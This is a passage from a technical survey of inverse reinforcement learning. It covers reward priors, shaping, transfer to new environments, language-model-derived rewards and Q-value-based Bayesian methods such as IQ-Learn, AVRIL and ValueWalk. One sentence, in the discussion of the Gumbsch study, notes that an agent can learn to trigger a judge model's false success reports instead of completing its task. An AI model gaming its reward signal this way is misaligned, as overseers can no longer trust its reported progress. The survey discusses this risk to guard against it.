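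This freedom is harmless until the environment changes. In the example with L, X and Y, suppose the rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the expert goes right and then chooses X. Suppose also that shaping gives the state where the agent chooses between X and Y a potential of 5. Going right then earns an extra 5γ, and the reward for each of the two actions that follow is reduced by 5, so the discounted total is unchanged. If a fault in the new environment sends the agent straight to Y when it goes right, the original reward makes left the better choice, by 0.5 to 0. Under the shaped reward, the agent still gets about 5 for going right but avoids the later deduction, so it goes right.

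The 1999 theorem holds in every environment, provided the shaping is recalculated from the states the agent reaches. An IRL method that learns one number per state and action cannot do this, because it has merged the shaping with the rest of the reward using the old transition probabilities. According to Lazzati and Metelli, Skalse and colleagues also showed in 2023 that rewards that fit the data equally well can lead to different optimal policies in a new environment.

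More varied evidence can replace the prior here. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an expert act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two suitable discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant. The environments have to differ enough that no change in v could explain both policies. If they barely meet this condition, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A known deadline can also help. If the reward stays the same over time, changes in the expert's choices as the deadline approaches can separate immediate rewards from later ones.

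Without such evidence, designers can look for rewards with a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that may change at every time step, so each step has its own set of unknown values. The paper selects either the reward that changes least often or one built from as few features as possible. Its algorithm finds the exact minimum number of changes, but one cannot confirm from the demonstrations that the expert's real goals change rarely.

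### Best case, worst case and average

Lazzati and Metelli study how to act when no further evidence or structure is available. Their learner knows the expert's policy in one environment and must act in another, possibly under a limit on some cost. They sort existing methods by how each method chooses among the rewards in the feasible set.

- **Best-case methods** pick any reward in the set and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli put maximum entropy IRL and Choi and Kim's MAP method in this group. The resulting policy is good if the chosen reward happens to be close to the expert's.
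- **Worst-case methods** minimise the largest loss that any reward in the set could cause. They need a bound on the rewards, since otherwise the largest loss can be infinite for every policy. They can be too cautious, and the optimisation is generally hard.
- **Average-case methods** give each reward a weight and minimise the weighted average loss. As with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior mean, the solution is to plan with the weighted average reward.

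These criteria can give three different answers. Suppose two rewards fit the expert's behaviour, the first with weight 0.9 and the second with weight 0.1. Route A loses 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second, route B loses 4 and 0, and route C loses 2 and 3. A best-case method that happens to pick the second reward takes B. A worst-case method takes C, whose largest loss is 3. An average-case method takes A, whose average loss is 1, compared with 3.6 for B and 2.1 for C.

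Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, but they replace the uniform box with weights of their own.

### A prior that treats policies alike

Their replacement limits the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards. The advantage A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s) is zero for an optimal action and negative for a worse one. Every reward that makes a deterministic policy π optimal has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a),

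where A(s, a) is zero for the action π takes and at most zero for the others. If all values lie between −C₁ and C₁ and no advantage is below −C₂, every policy has an equally large box of possible values and advantages. But converting them into rewards multiplies the volume by |det(I − γT^π)|, which differs between policies. Lazzati and Metelli cancel this factor by multiplying C₁ by

k_π = |det(I − γT^π)|^(−1/|S|).

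All deterministic policies then receive the same volume. The two models with imperfect experts need no correction because their conversion factor does not depend on the policy.

The weighted average reward, or centroid, now has a simple formula. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and the shaping terms disappear. After rescaling, the centroids are:

- **Optimal expert:** 1 for the expert's action in a visited state, 0 for any other action there, and 1/|A| for every action in an unvisited state, where |A| is the number of actions.
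- **Soft-optimal expert:** log π(a | s).
- **Boltzmann-rational expert:** log( π(a | s) / max over a′ of π(a′ | s) ).

The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. In the two-action example, the observed frequencies give rewards of −0.29 for a and −1.39 for b under the soft-optimal model, and 0 and −1.10 under the Boltzmann model. The gap between the two rewards is ln 3 in both cases, whereas the Gaussian prior shrank it towards zero.

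The learner can estimate these rewards from recorded actions, without MCMC or a model of the original environment. If the expert is optimal, the recordings only have to include every state the expert visits. If there are 100 such states and each appears in at least 10 per cent of episodes, 76 episodes are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability 0.95 (provided the episodes have at least as many steps as the environment has states). If the model of the expert is right, the centroid's optimal policy in the original environment is also optimal there for the expert's true reward.

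### Replaying actions in a reversed world

Lazzati and Metelli tested how the centroids behave in a new environment, using 10 × 10 grids with five actions (moving in four directions and staying put). The new environment reversed the directions, so "left" moved the agent right. Some simulations also blocked certain cells. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped, and another chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities.

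The centroid policies resembled a "mimic" policy, which replays the expert's behaviour by matching how often the expert took each action in each state, as closely as the new environment allows. The mimic gives more weight to states the expert visited often or early, whereas the centroids weight all visited states equally.

Replaying an expert's actions is a questionable goal when those actions have new effects. For example, suppose an optimal expert presses "right" in four cells and stops in the fifth, and the learner starts in the first cell of the reversed world. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy under the centroid is to walk to the fifth cell and stay there, for a value of about 16.3. With a discount factor of 0.7, the learner does better by moving back and forth between the first cell and an unvisited neighbour, pressing "right" each time it returns to the first cell. This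 policy has a value of about 2.2, compared with 0.8 for walking to the fifth cell, but it would be useless to an expert who wanted to reach the fifth cell.

More demonstrations can make this worse. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert visits every state, planning with the centroid gives the policy that was optimal for the expert's reward in the old environment, whatever the new transition probabilities and discount factor. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose choices are partly random, this policy takes the action the expert chose most often in each state. A learner in the reversed world would press "right" wherever the expert usually did, even if this always took it away from the goal. It would repeat old actions, as in behavioural cloning, and lose the main benefit of inferring a reward, which is being able to adapt to new surroundings.

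The cause is the step that sets the average of V to zero. V is the value the expert expects from later states, so removing it attributes the expert's entire preference for an action to the action itself. Cao and colleagues note that a constant value function corresponds to a myopic expert, who ignores the future. The soft-optimal centroid is the reward such an expert would have. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had shown in 2017 that this reward can fail in new environments, and had added assumptions to avoid the problem.

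### Neutral in one environment only

The new prior's neutrality also depends on the environment where the expert was observed. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states. In the old environment, both actions in s₁ lead back to s₁. In the new one, one action still leads back to s₁, but the other leads permanently to s₂. With a discount factor near 1, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, the prior probability that staying in s₁ is optimal is only a third, and it falls towards a quarter as C₂ grows. Under the uniform prior over a box, which they rejected, staying and leaving would be equally likely to be optimal.

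Even in the old environment, the prior is an odd description of an expert. In the proof with s₁ and s₂, a discount factor of 0.99 gives k_π = 100 for policies that stay in s₁ and 10 for those that leave. Experts who stay may therefore have values ten times as large as those of experts who leave, and this difference serves only to equalise the volumes.

For imperfect experts, equal volume also depends on how we measure differences between policies. In the two-action example, equal volume makes the log-odds of choosing action a uniform. If the prior excludes policies that give either action a probability below 0.01, there is a 24 per cent prior probability that the expert chooses action a between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. It would be 51 per cent if p, the probability of choosing action a, were uniform instead.

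Lazzati and Metelli call their prior a mathematical tool for choosing a policy that is less optimistic than the best case and less conservative than the worst, and they do not claim that experts' rewards follow it. This answers the objection that a person's goals should not depend on where someone happened to observe them. But it also weakens the argument for averaging, because minimising an average loss makes sense when the weights reflect how probable each reward is, and these weights reflect only a wish to treat policies equally. A designer who knows what experts of a certain kind tend to want can choose better-justified weights.

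## Where informative reward priors come from

Ramachandran and Amir chose their priors by hand. Later methods take prior knowledge from the structure of the reward, other experts, earlier training or language models. Some use a prior in the strict sense, a probability distribution that does not depend on the demonstrations. Others use a penalty, a starting point or a set of candidate rewards, which steer the learner towards some rewards without assigning probabilities.

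### Structure in the reward

The Ising prior links the rewards of neighbouring states. A Gaussian process links the rewards of similar states, even if they are far apart. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, described each state by a list of features x, such as its distances to various objects. They gave the rewards of all states a joint Gaussian distribution in which the covariance between two rewards depends on the features of the two states:

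k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −½ × sum of λ_f (x_f − x′_f)² over all features f ).

Here σ² is the prior variance of each reward, and the weight λ_f sets how much feature f affects the reward. If two states differ by 1 in feature f and are otherwise identical, the correlation between their rewards is 0.61 when λ_f = 1 and 0.995 when λ_f = 0.01. A feature with a tiny weight therefore has almost no effect on the reward.

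Suppose actions a and b in the two-action example have similar features, and their rewards have a prior correlation of 0.9. The prior variance of the gap between the rewards falls from 2 to 0.2. The estimated gap falls from 0.68 to 0.17, and the predicted probability that the expert chooses a falls from 0.66 to 0.54.

Levine and colleagues infer the rewards and the feature weights together by maximising

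log P(D | rewards) + log P(rewards | weights) + log P(weights).

The last term favours a small number of relevant features and prevents the objective from growing without limit as all rewards shrink to zero. For fixed weights, the Gaussian process is a probability distribution over rewards. But the learner estimates the weights and rewards from the same demonstrations, so it partly fits its prior to the data.

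Levine and colleagues tested the method on 32 × 32 grids with coloured objects. Cells near objects of two particular colours had a positive reward, cells near only the first colour had a negative one, and all other cells had none. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the inferred rewards led to policies as good as those for the true reward. The inferred rewards also worked well in new grids with the objects moved, and irrelevant colours did little harm. Maximum entropy IRL did worse even with a Laplace prior, because it could represent the reward only as a weighted sum of features. The simulated experts followed the behaviour model used in the likelihood, which favoured both methods.

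This kernel (the covariance function) favours rewards that vary smoothly with the features, so it can mislead the learner if the reward changes abruptly. Levine and colleagues therefore offer a second kernel that allows rapid changes around a learned threshold. The search for the threshold can get stuck at a wrong value, so they restart it several times.

Other assumptions concern how the reward changes over time. Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to differ at every time step, but assume either that it seldom changes or that it combines few features. The first assumption can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Their test grid has 25 states, five actions and 50 time steps, so the expert's exact policy supplies 5,000 independent numbers for 6,250 unknown rewards. If the reward changes only five times, there are six reward functions with 750 unknown values in total. Having fewer unknowns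 than numbers does not guarantee a unique answer, and a reward that lasts only a step or two may remain ambiguous.

To find the reward with the fewest changes, the algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards. It extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy there, then starts another. For the assumption about features, Shehab and colleagues arrange the rewards in a matrix with one column per time step and look for a low-rank solution. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. They call both assumptions priors, though each is a rule for picking one reward from the feasible set rather than a probability distribution.

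With limited data, the first rule misses changes in goals. In ten test problems with five changes each, the algorithm found all the changes when given the exact policy or 8 million demonstrations. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million demonstrations and 1.1 with 200,000. The algorithm must accept any reward consistent with the noisy policy estimate, and with little data the simplest such reward has too few changes.

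The few-features rule did well in a transfer test, in which the learner knew the exact policy in one grid and had to predict the expert's behaviour after the researchers added barriers. Its predictions had a log-likelihood of −1.252 (higher is better), close to the −1.250 of the true reward. Reusing the old policy, without inferring a reward, scored −1.285. This was better than two other IRL methods, which scored −1.324 and −1.355.

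### Other experts and tasks

In the two-action example, the designer's belief that b is worth 1 more than a could come from observing other experts. Suppose the learner has watched many people face the same choice and inferred that their reward gaps r(a) − r(b) average −1. It can use this average as the prior mean for a new expert's gap, and the variance between people as the prior variance. The less the gaps vary between people, the more confidently the learner expects the new expert to prefer b.

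Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this idea into a hierarchical model, which describes a population of experts as well as each individual:

(ψ, ξ) ~ η,  ρ_m ~ ψ,  π_m ~ ξ(· | ρ_m).

The symbol ~ means "is distributed as". The distribution of rewards in the population is ψ, the reward of expert m is ρ_m, and ξ describes how that reward leads to the expert's policy π_m. The designer chooses only η, a prior over the distributions ψ and ξ. The demonstrations of all experts help correct this prior. The same model covers one expert who performs several tasks.

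In one version, the experts are Boltzmann-rational, each with their own β. The state rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale so that it isn't confounded with β.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the softmax awkward and hard to justify, so they also propose a model without it. The designer specifies a prior on how far the expert's policy falls short of the optimum. The learner infers the policy from the demonstrations, and for each possible shortfall ε it keeps only the rewards under which that policy loses less than ε in every state. In the two-action example, a policy that chooses a three times out of four loses 0.25 if a is worth 1 more than b, and 0.75 if b is worth 1 more than a. With ε = 0.5, only the first of these rewards remains possible.

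In tests on random decision problems, the hierarchical model lost less value than a model with a single reward for everyone, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. The single-reward model slowly got worse as tasks were added because no single reward could explain them all. These tests suited the hierarchical model because the true rewards came from the kind of population it assumes.

A hierarchical prior pulls unusual experts towards the rest of the population. This is a problem if the population consists of distinct types, because the average may then describe nobody. A Dirichlet-process mixture handles such types without a preset number of them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* uses this generative model:

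G ~ DP(α, G₀),  wᵢ ~ G,  τᵢ ~ p(τ | wᵢ).

Each demonstration τᵢ has a weight vector wᵢ, and the reward of a state is the sum of its features weighted by wᵢ. The weight vectors come from a random distribution G, drawn from a Dirichlet process with a standard normal base distribution G₀. G is discrete, so several demonstrations can have exactly the same weights and form a cluster.

The sampler reassigns one demonstration at a time. It adds the demonstration to an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations already there, times the likelihood of the new one under that cluster's weights. It starts a new cluster with probability proportional to α times the likelihood under new weights drawn from G₀. α therefore encodes a prior belief about how many types there are. For 20 demonstrations, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 8.5 with α = 5,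 the value used in the main experiments, and about 3.6 with α = 1.

The experiment used 20 demonstrations, half from an expert who preferred red objects to blue ones and half from an expert with the opposite preference. The sampler separated the two groups perfectly after 500 rounds, although test runs of 300 rounds ended with three or four clusters.

The inferred rewards were much less accurate. After scaling all weight vectors to length 1, the average distance between the true and inferred vectors was 1.355. Perpendicular vectors of that length are about 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights had little in common with the true ones. A method that fitted one reward to all the demonstrations had a lower error of 1.194. Some of the error may be harmless. The grid contained no blue or yellow objects, so the weights for those colours had no effect on behaviour and were determined by the prior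 alone.

With three types of expert, the clusters only partly matched the true groups. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.58 in one grid and 0.48 in another. The paper states that the sampler found three clusters in every run, but also that it repeatedly merged two of them in the second grid because the experts' paths overlapped. A mixture prior cannot separate experts who have different goals but behave alike.

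Both the hierarchical model and the Dirichlet-process mixture are genuine probability distributions over rewards.

### Earlier training

A learner that has inferred rewards for many tasks can also use that experience as a starting point for the next one. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent the reward by a neural network that takes images as input. They look for initial parameters θ that a few demonstrations can quickly adapt to a new task. For each training task, the learner takes a small step of size δ that improves the fit to some of the demonstrations:

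φ = θ − δ ∇L(θ),

where L is the negative log-likelihood. It then measures how well the adapted parameters φ fit other demonstrations of the same task, and adjusts θ to improve this fit across all training tasks. When a new task arrives, the learner starts from θ and takes up to 20 such steps.

A simple case shows why a starting point acts like a prior. Suppose the reward has one parameter and the loss is ½(φ − φ̂)², so the demonstrations alone favour φ̂. After k steps from θ, the parameter is

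φ_k = φ̂ + (1 − δ)^k (θ − φ̂).

The estimate is a weighted average of φ̂ and θ. With δ = 0.1, the weight on θ is 0.59 after five steps and 0.12 after twenty. A Gaussian prior with mean θ and variance τ² gives a MAP estimate of the same form, with a weight of 1/(1 + τ²) on θ. Stopping earlier therefore has the same effect as being more confident in the prior, with five steps corresponding to a prior variance of 0.69 and twenty steps to 7.2.

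This equivalence is exact only for quadratic losses. Xu and colleagues call it a coarse approximation for deep networks, whose adapted parameters are unlikely to be the peak of any posterior. The gradient also averages over the demonstrations, so in the simple case the weight on θ depends on the number of gradient steps and does not change with the amount of data, as it would under a fixed Gaussian prior.

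Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses with five demonstrations per task. In each task, the robot had to go to a place or object, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Starting point | Carrying, familiar houses | Going, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Going, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
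| Random | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Meta-learned, without adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

The meta-learned start helped most with the harder task. Ordinary pre-training used the same earlier tasks but did worse than a random start. It fits a single reward to all the tasks, and such a compromise can be hard to adapt. In a second test, on navigation in small image-based worlds, the method did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, but learning from scratch did equally well with about 20.

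The method assumes that new tasks resemble the training tasks. It worked with unfamiliar objects and houses, but its starting point could still mislead the learner if the training tasks share a goal that the new expert lacks.

### Language models

Language models can supply general knowledge about a task even if the learner has no experience with similar tasks. They can pick out relevant features, propose rewards or write a complete reward function.

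In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), *Masked IRL*, a person gives a robot demonstrations and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model, GPT-4o, then marks which parts of the state matter. The state has 19 components, which describe the positions of the robot's gripper, a table, a laptop and a person, among other things. During training, the learner adds random noise to each component that the model marked as irrelevant and pays a penalty if the reward changes:

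penalty = λ × average of | r(state with noise) − r(state) |.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the components and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, an irrelevant component with weight w adds λ|w|/2 to the penalty, which is equivalent to a Laplace prior on that weight. The actual reward is a neural network, for which the penalty has no such simple interpretation. The method also does not compute a posterior.

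In simulation, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the method that used masks. For clear instructions about one feature, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant component, but about a fifth of the components they included were irrelevant. For ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half of the included components were irrelevant, and the masks missed 9 per cent of the relevant ones.

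Wrongly masking a component is more dangerous than wrongly keeping one, because the reward may depend on the masked component. Hwang and colleagues penalized the use of masked components, and also tried deleting them entirely. Deletion worked with correct masks but did poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations increased. With the penalty, the learner can still use a wrongly masked component if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

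When an instruction is ambiguous, another model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person meant. Its answer included the right meaning 76.4 per cent of the time. The learner then uses the same demonstration both to choose the mask and to fit the reward, so the mask is no longer strictly a prior, and a misleading demonstration can distort both steps.

*GRACE* goes further and has a language model write the rewards as Python code. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use the following procedure:

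1. The model examines expert demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward functions.
2. Each function gets a score for how well it separates the expert's states from those of other policies, such as a random one.
3. The model rewrites promising functions after seeing some of the states they misjudged, and the search keeps the best versions.
4. For some tasks, an agent trains on the best reward. Its behaviour supplies new examples of non-expert states, and the search continues.

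The prior knowledge is in which programs the language model tends to write. GRACE selects programs by their scores and does not weight them by the probabilities the model assigns to them. The model's proposals also depend on the demonstrations, so they act like a prior but are not strictly one.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a ball or opening doors. They compared it with GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as a reward. When one reward had to cover many tasks, agents trained with GRACE succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for GAIL and 95 per cent for the true reward. GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000.

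BabyAI's public levels may have been in the language model's training data, so Sapora and colleagues also created new levels. On one of these, agents succeeded 35 per cent of the time with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true one, the largest gap among the tasks listed. On another, agents succeeded only 9 per cent of the time with either reward, so that level provides little evidence about the quality of GRACE's reward.

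GRACE also did worse with complex numerical states. On a simulated humanoid robot, its returns were about a tenth lower than those of GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have difficulty with the long lists of numbers that describe the robot. A high score also does not guarantee a useful reward. In a task with two doors, agents got stuck when they trained on the first reward the search produced. They learned the task only after the model rewrote the reward to give more guidance along the way.

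Demonstrations can also correct a language model's judgement before the learner relies on it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether a robot has completed its task. On a task of picking up a can and placing it correctly, the model wrongly reported success in 26.1 per cent of the unfinished clips. A second model then repeatedly rewrote the first model's instruction and tested each version on clips from three demonstrations. False reports of success fell to zero, but the share of real successes the first model detected also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent.

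Gumbsch and colleagues gave much more weight to avoiding false successes, because an agent can learn to produce them instead of completing the task. They chose the instruction using the same three demonstrations that the rates come from, so the rates may be too optimistic for new videos. The new instructions did lead to better policies in simulation and on a real robot.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a complete reward function and learn a correction to it:

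r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a).

The supplied reward r₀ may come from a person, a language model or an earlier IRL run. The correction r′ comes from a teacher's preferences between pairs of short pieces of behaviour instead of from demonstrations. The probability that the teacher prefers one piece is assumed to be a softmax of the two pieces' total rewards.

The method is derived from a Gaussian prior centred on r₀, which would penalise the squared correction. In practice, the method drops this penalty and limits the correction to between −1 and 1. This is closer to a uniform prior over a range around r₀, which rules out rewards outside the range but doesn't penalise corrections within it.

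In robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, all the supplied rewards helped, and one written by GPT-5 gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning. The preferences could correct even a very bad prior. In a button-pressing task, the robot still reached a 100 per cent success rate when the sign of a hand-written reward was reversed. The network that computes the correction receives r₀ as an input, so it can learn that low values of r₀ are good.

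The language model did less well on walking tasks from another benchmark, DM-Control, where its reward led to slower learning than a hand-written one. The paper does not report that learning was slower than with no prior. For a two-legged walker with a target speed of 1 metre per second, GPT-5's reward added together points for speed, posture and height. A robot that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum reward, and speeding up to 0.25 metres per second raises this only to about 51 per cent. Under the benchmark's true reward, the same change raises the score from 17 to 38 per cent of the maximum.

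The reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation, because the hand-written reward depended only on whether the robot was upright, so it also gave the maximum reward for standing still. Unlike the hand-written reward, GPT-5's penalised the robot for exceeding the target speed or height. The task has no such penalty, so the preferences had to correct this as well.

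## Inferring rewards through optimal values

In Bayesian IRL, combining a reward prior with demonstrations is slow, whatever the prior's source. The likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, and finding these for a single candidate reward means solving a planning problem. PolicyWalk has to do this repeatedly. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a deep Q-network for one reward can take hours in a complex environment.

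One way to avoid repeated planning is to estimate the likelihood from earlier tasks. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, assume that the learner has demonstrations from training tasks whose rewards are known. They estimate how probable an action is under a candidate reward from what experts did in similar states under similar rewards, giving closer matches more weight. They put the knowledge from earlier tasks into the likelihood rather than the prior because they worry that an informative prior could introduce bias. The method works only if the training tasks include rewards close to the candidate.

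Other methods need no training tasks. They start from Q-values and calculate the reward that would produce them.

### The inverse Bellman equation

Rearranging the recursive equation for optimal Q-values gives the inverse Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ].

To compute Q-values from a known reward, a planner has to apply the original equation repeatedly until the values converge, because the unknown Q-values appear on both sides. Computing the reward from known Q-values takes only one subtraction. For example, suppose an action has a Q-value of 6 and leads to a state where the two available actions have Q-values of 3 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the action's reward is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5.

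Any table with one number for each state and action is the optimal Q-function of exactly one reward function, so a learner can search over Q-values without constraints. The softmax of the Q-values gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the inverse Bellman equation gives the reward to which the prior applies.

Computing the expectation over next states still requires transition probabilities or recorded transitions. Many methods use the single next state in the recording, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic. If the reward must depend only on the state, the learner can search over state values V∗ instead of Q-values, because most tables of Q-values imply different rewards for different actions in the same state. The reward is then r(s) = V∗(s) − γ max over a of E[V∗(s′)].

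### A reward prior rewritten over Q-values

A prior over rewards implies a prior over Q-values, but the two can have different shapes. Consider all Q-values with the same greedy policy π, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. For these, the inverse Bellman equation is linear:

r = (I − γP_π) Q.

Here r and Q list the values for all state-action pairs. The entry of P_π for (s, a) and (s′, a′) is p(s′ | s, a) if π takes a′ in s′, and zero otherwise. The usual rule for changing variables then gives the density of the Q-values:

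p_Q(Q) = p_R(r) × det(I − γP_π).

The determinant is the factor by which the map from Q-values to rewards scales volumes. It is positive when γ is below 1, and it changes only when the greedy policy does.

In the two-state environment, the agent can stay in s₁ or move permanently to s₂. With γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.1² = 0.01 if staying is the better action in s₁, and 0.1 if leaving is. A prior that is flat over rewards therefore has ten times as much density on Q-values for which leaving is optimal. An agent who stays collects the reward of s₁ repeatedly, so raising that reward by 0.1 raises the Q-value of staying by 1, which spreads the same prior probability over a wider range of Q-values. Conversely, a prior that is flat over Q-values has ten times as much density on rewards that make staying optimal.

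This determinant equals the factor |det(I − γT^π)| that Lazzati and Metelli had to cancel to treat policies equally. It is 1 in the two-action example because the Q-values there equal the rewards.

Bajgar and colleagues found in 2024 that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. This is plausible when the demonstrations and the prior already determine most of the greedy policy, but the example shows that omitting it can matter in other cases. A prior over Q-values obtained by this change of variables is still a prior over rewards, expressed in different coordinates, whereas Syed and Schapire's value-based prior is a prior over policies.

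### One Q-function in IQ-Learn

The simplest use of the inverse equation is to look for a single best Q-function. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, do this for a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus entropy. The maximum in the Bellman equation then becomes a smooth version of it:

V(s) = log( sum of exp Q(s, a) over all actions a ).

Economists use the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. In it, people always pick the best option, but private random shocks affect what each option is worth to them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that suitably scaled shocks lead to the same Q-values and choice probabilities.

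If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, one version of IQ-Learn minimises

average of [ −log π(a | s) ] + (1/4α) × average of [ Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ]²,

where log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty this is behavioural cloning. The quantity in the squared brackets is the implied reward, so the penalty acts like a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Like any reward prior, the penalty alone chooses between rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping.

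IQ-Learn can also train by interacting with the environment. Given one demonstration on a simulated humanoid robot, it achieved a return of 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL achieved 233. On a hopping robot, the inferred rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. But the inferred rewards depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot simply be transferred to new environments.

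Later theory has clarified when learning Q-functions from demonstrations is reliable. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, developed a related algorithm that can match any expert to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² demonstrated state-action pairs, provided that the Q-values of every policy are weighted sums of known features. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that if the learner's model is only assumed to be able to represent the expert's own Q-values, an important class of value-based methods, including popular ones, can fall short of the expert even with unlimited recorded data. The choice of model for the Q-values is therefore also prior knowledge, and the data may not correct a poor choice.

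### AVRIL

IQ-Learn returns one reward and no measure of uncertainty. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), keeps a distribution over rewards. It uses variational inference, which picks the member of a simple family of distributions that comes closest to the posterior. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for each reward, which define a Gaussian distribution q. Another network gives the Q-values. Training maximises the sum over demonstrations of

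log P(a | s, Q) − KL( q ‖ prior ) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q is from the reward prior. The last term links the networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under q. If the prior is standard normal and the networks match, the divergence adds half the squared implied reward to the loss, much like IQ-Learn's penalty.

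Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to intensive care records. The task was to predict each day whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL predicted the doctors' decisions more accurately than the other methods they compared, but the accuracy score did not measure whether patients did better. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense.

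AVRIL's weakness is that it has only one Q-function. Many Q-functions may be compatible with the demonstrations, but the distribution over rewards is tied to one of them and becomes too narrow. The distribution's width also depends on λ. If the objective covers all states and actions, and one reward has no effect on any demonstrated choice, that reward's posterior variance should equal its prior variance. But the objective is highest when the posterior variance is (1 − λ) times the prior variance, and for λ ≥ 1 the posterior variance shrinks to zero.

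In practice the change can be more abrupt. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested AVRIL on a grid with nine states. With λ = 0.1, the distribution was essentially the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing new demonstrations.

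### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the 2024 method of Bajgar and colleagues, returns to sampling but moves through Q-values instead of rewards. Each step works as follows:

1. Propose a new set of Q-values.
2. Calculate the rewards with the inverse Bellman equation.
3. Multiply the prior density of these rewards by the determinant and by the likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. Use the result to accept or reject the proposal.

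No step requires planning, and the calculation is differentiable. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to propose distant points that are still probable. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, which is a sample that adds as much information as an independent draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
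| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the better sampler made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and working with Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, the samples from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly.

The samples also show alternative explanations that a single estimate would leave out. In the small grid, the expert walked to a corner where the episode ended. The posterior allowed a positive reward there. It also allowed a mildly negative one, but only when the other rewards were negative too, because the expert might have been escaping worse rewards elsewhere.

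For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that computes Q-values, and applies the prior to the implied rewards at selected points. This version omits the determinant, so the prior it uses only approximates the stated one. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. Training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

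### How QVIRL approximates the posterior

Bajgar and colleagues presented Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL) in August 2026. It combines AVRIL's faster approach with a full distribution over Q-values.

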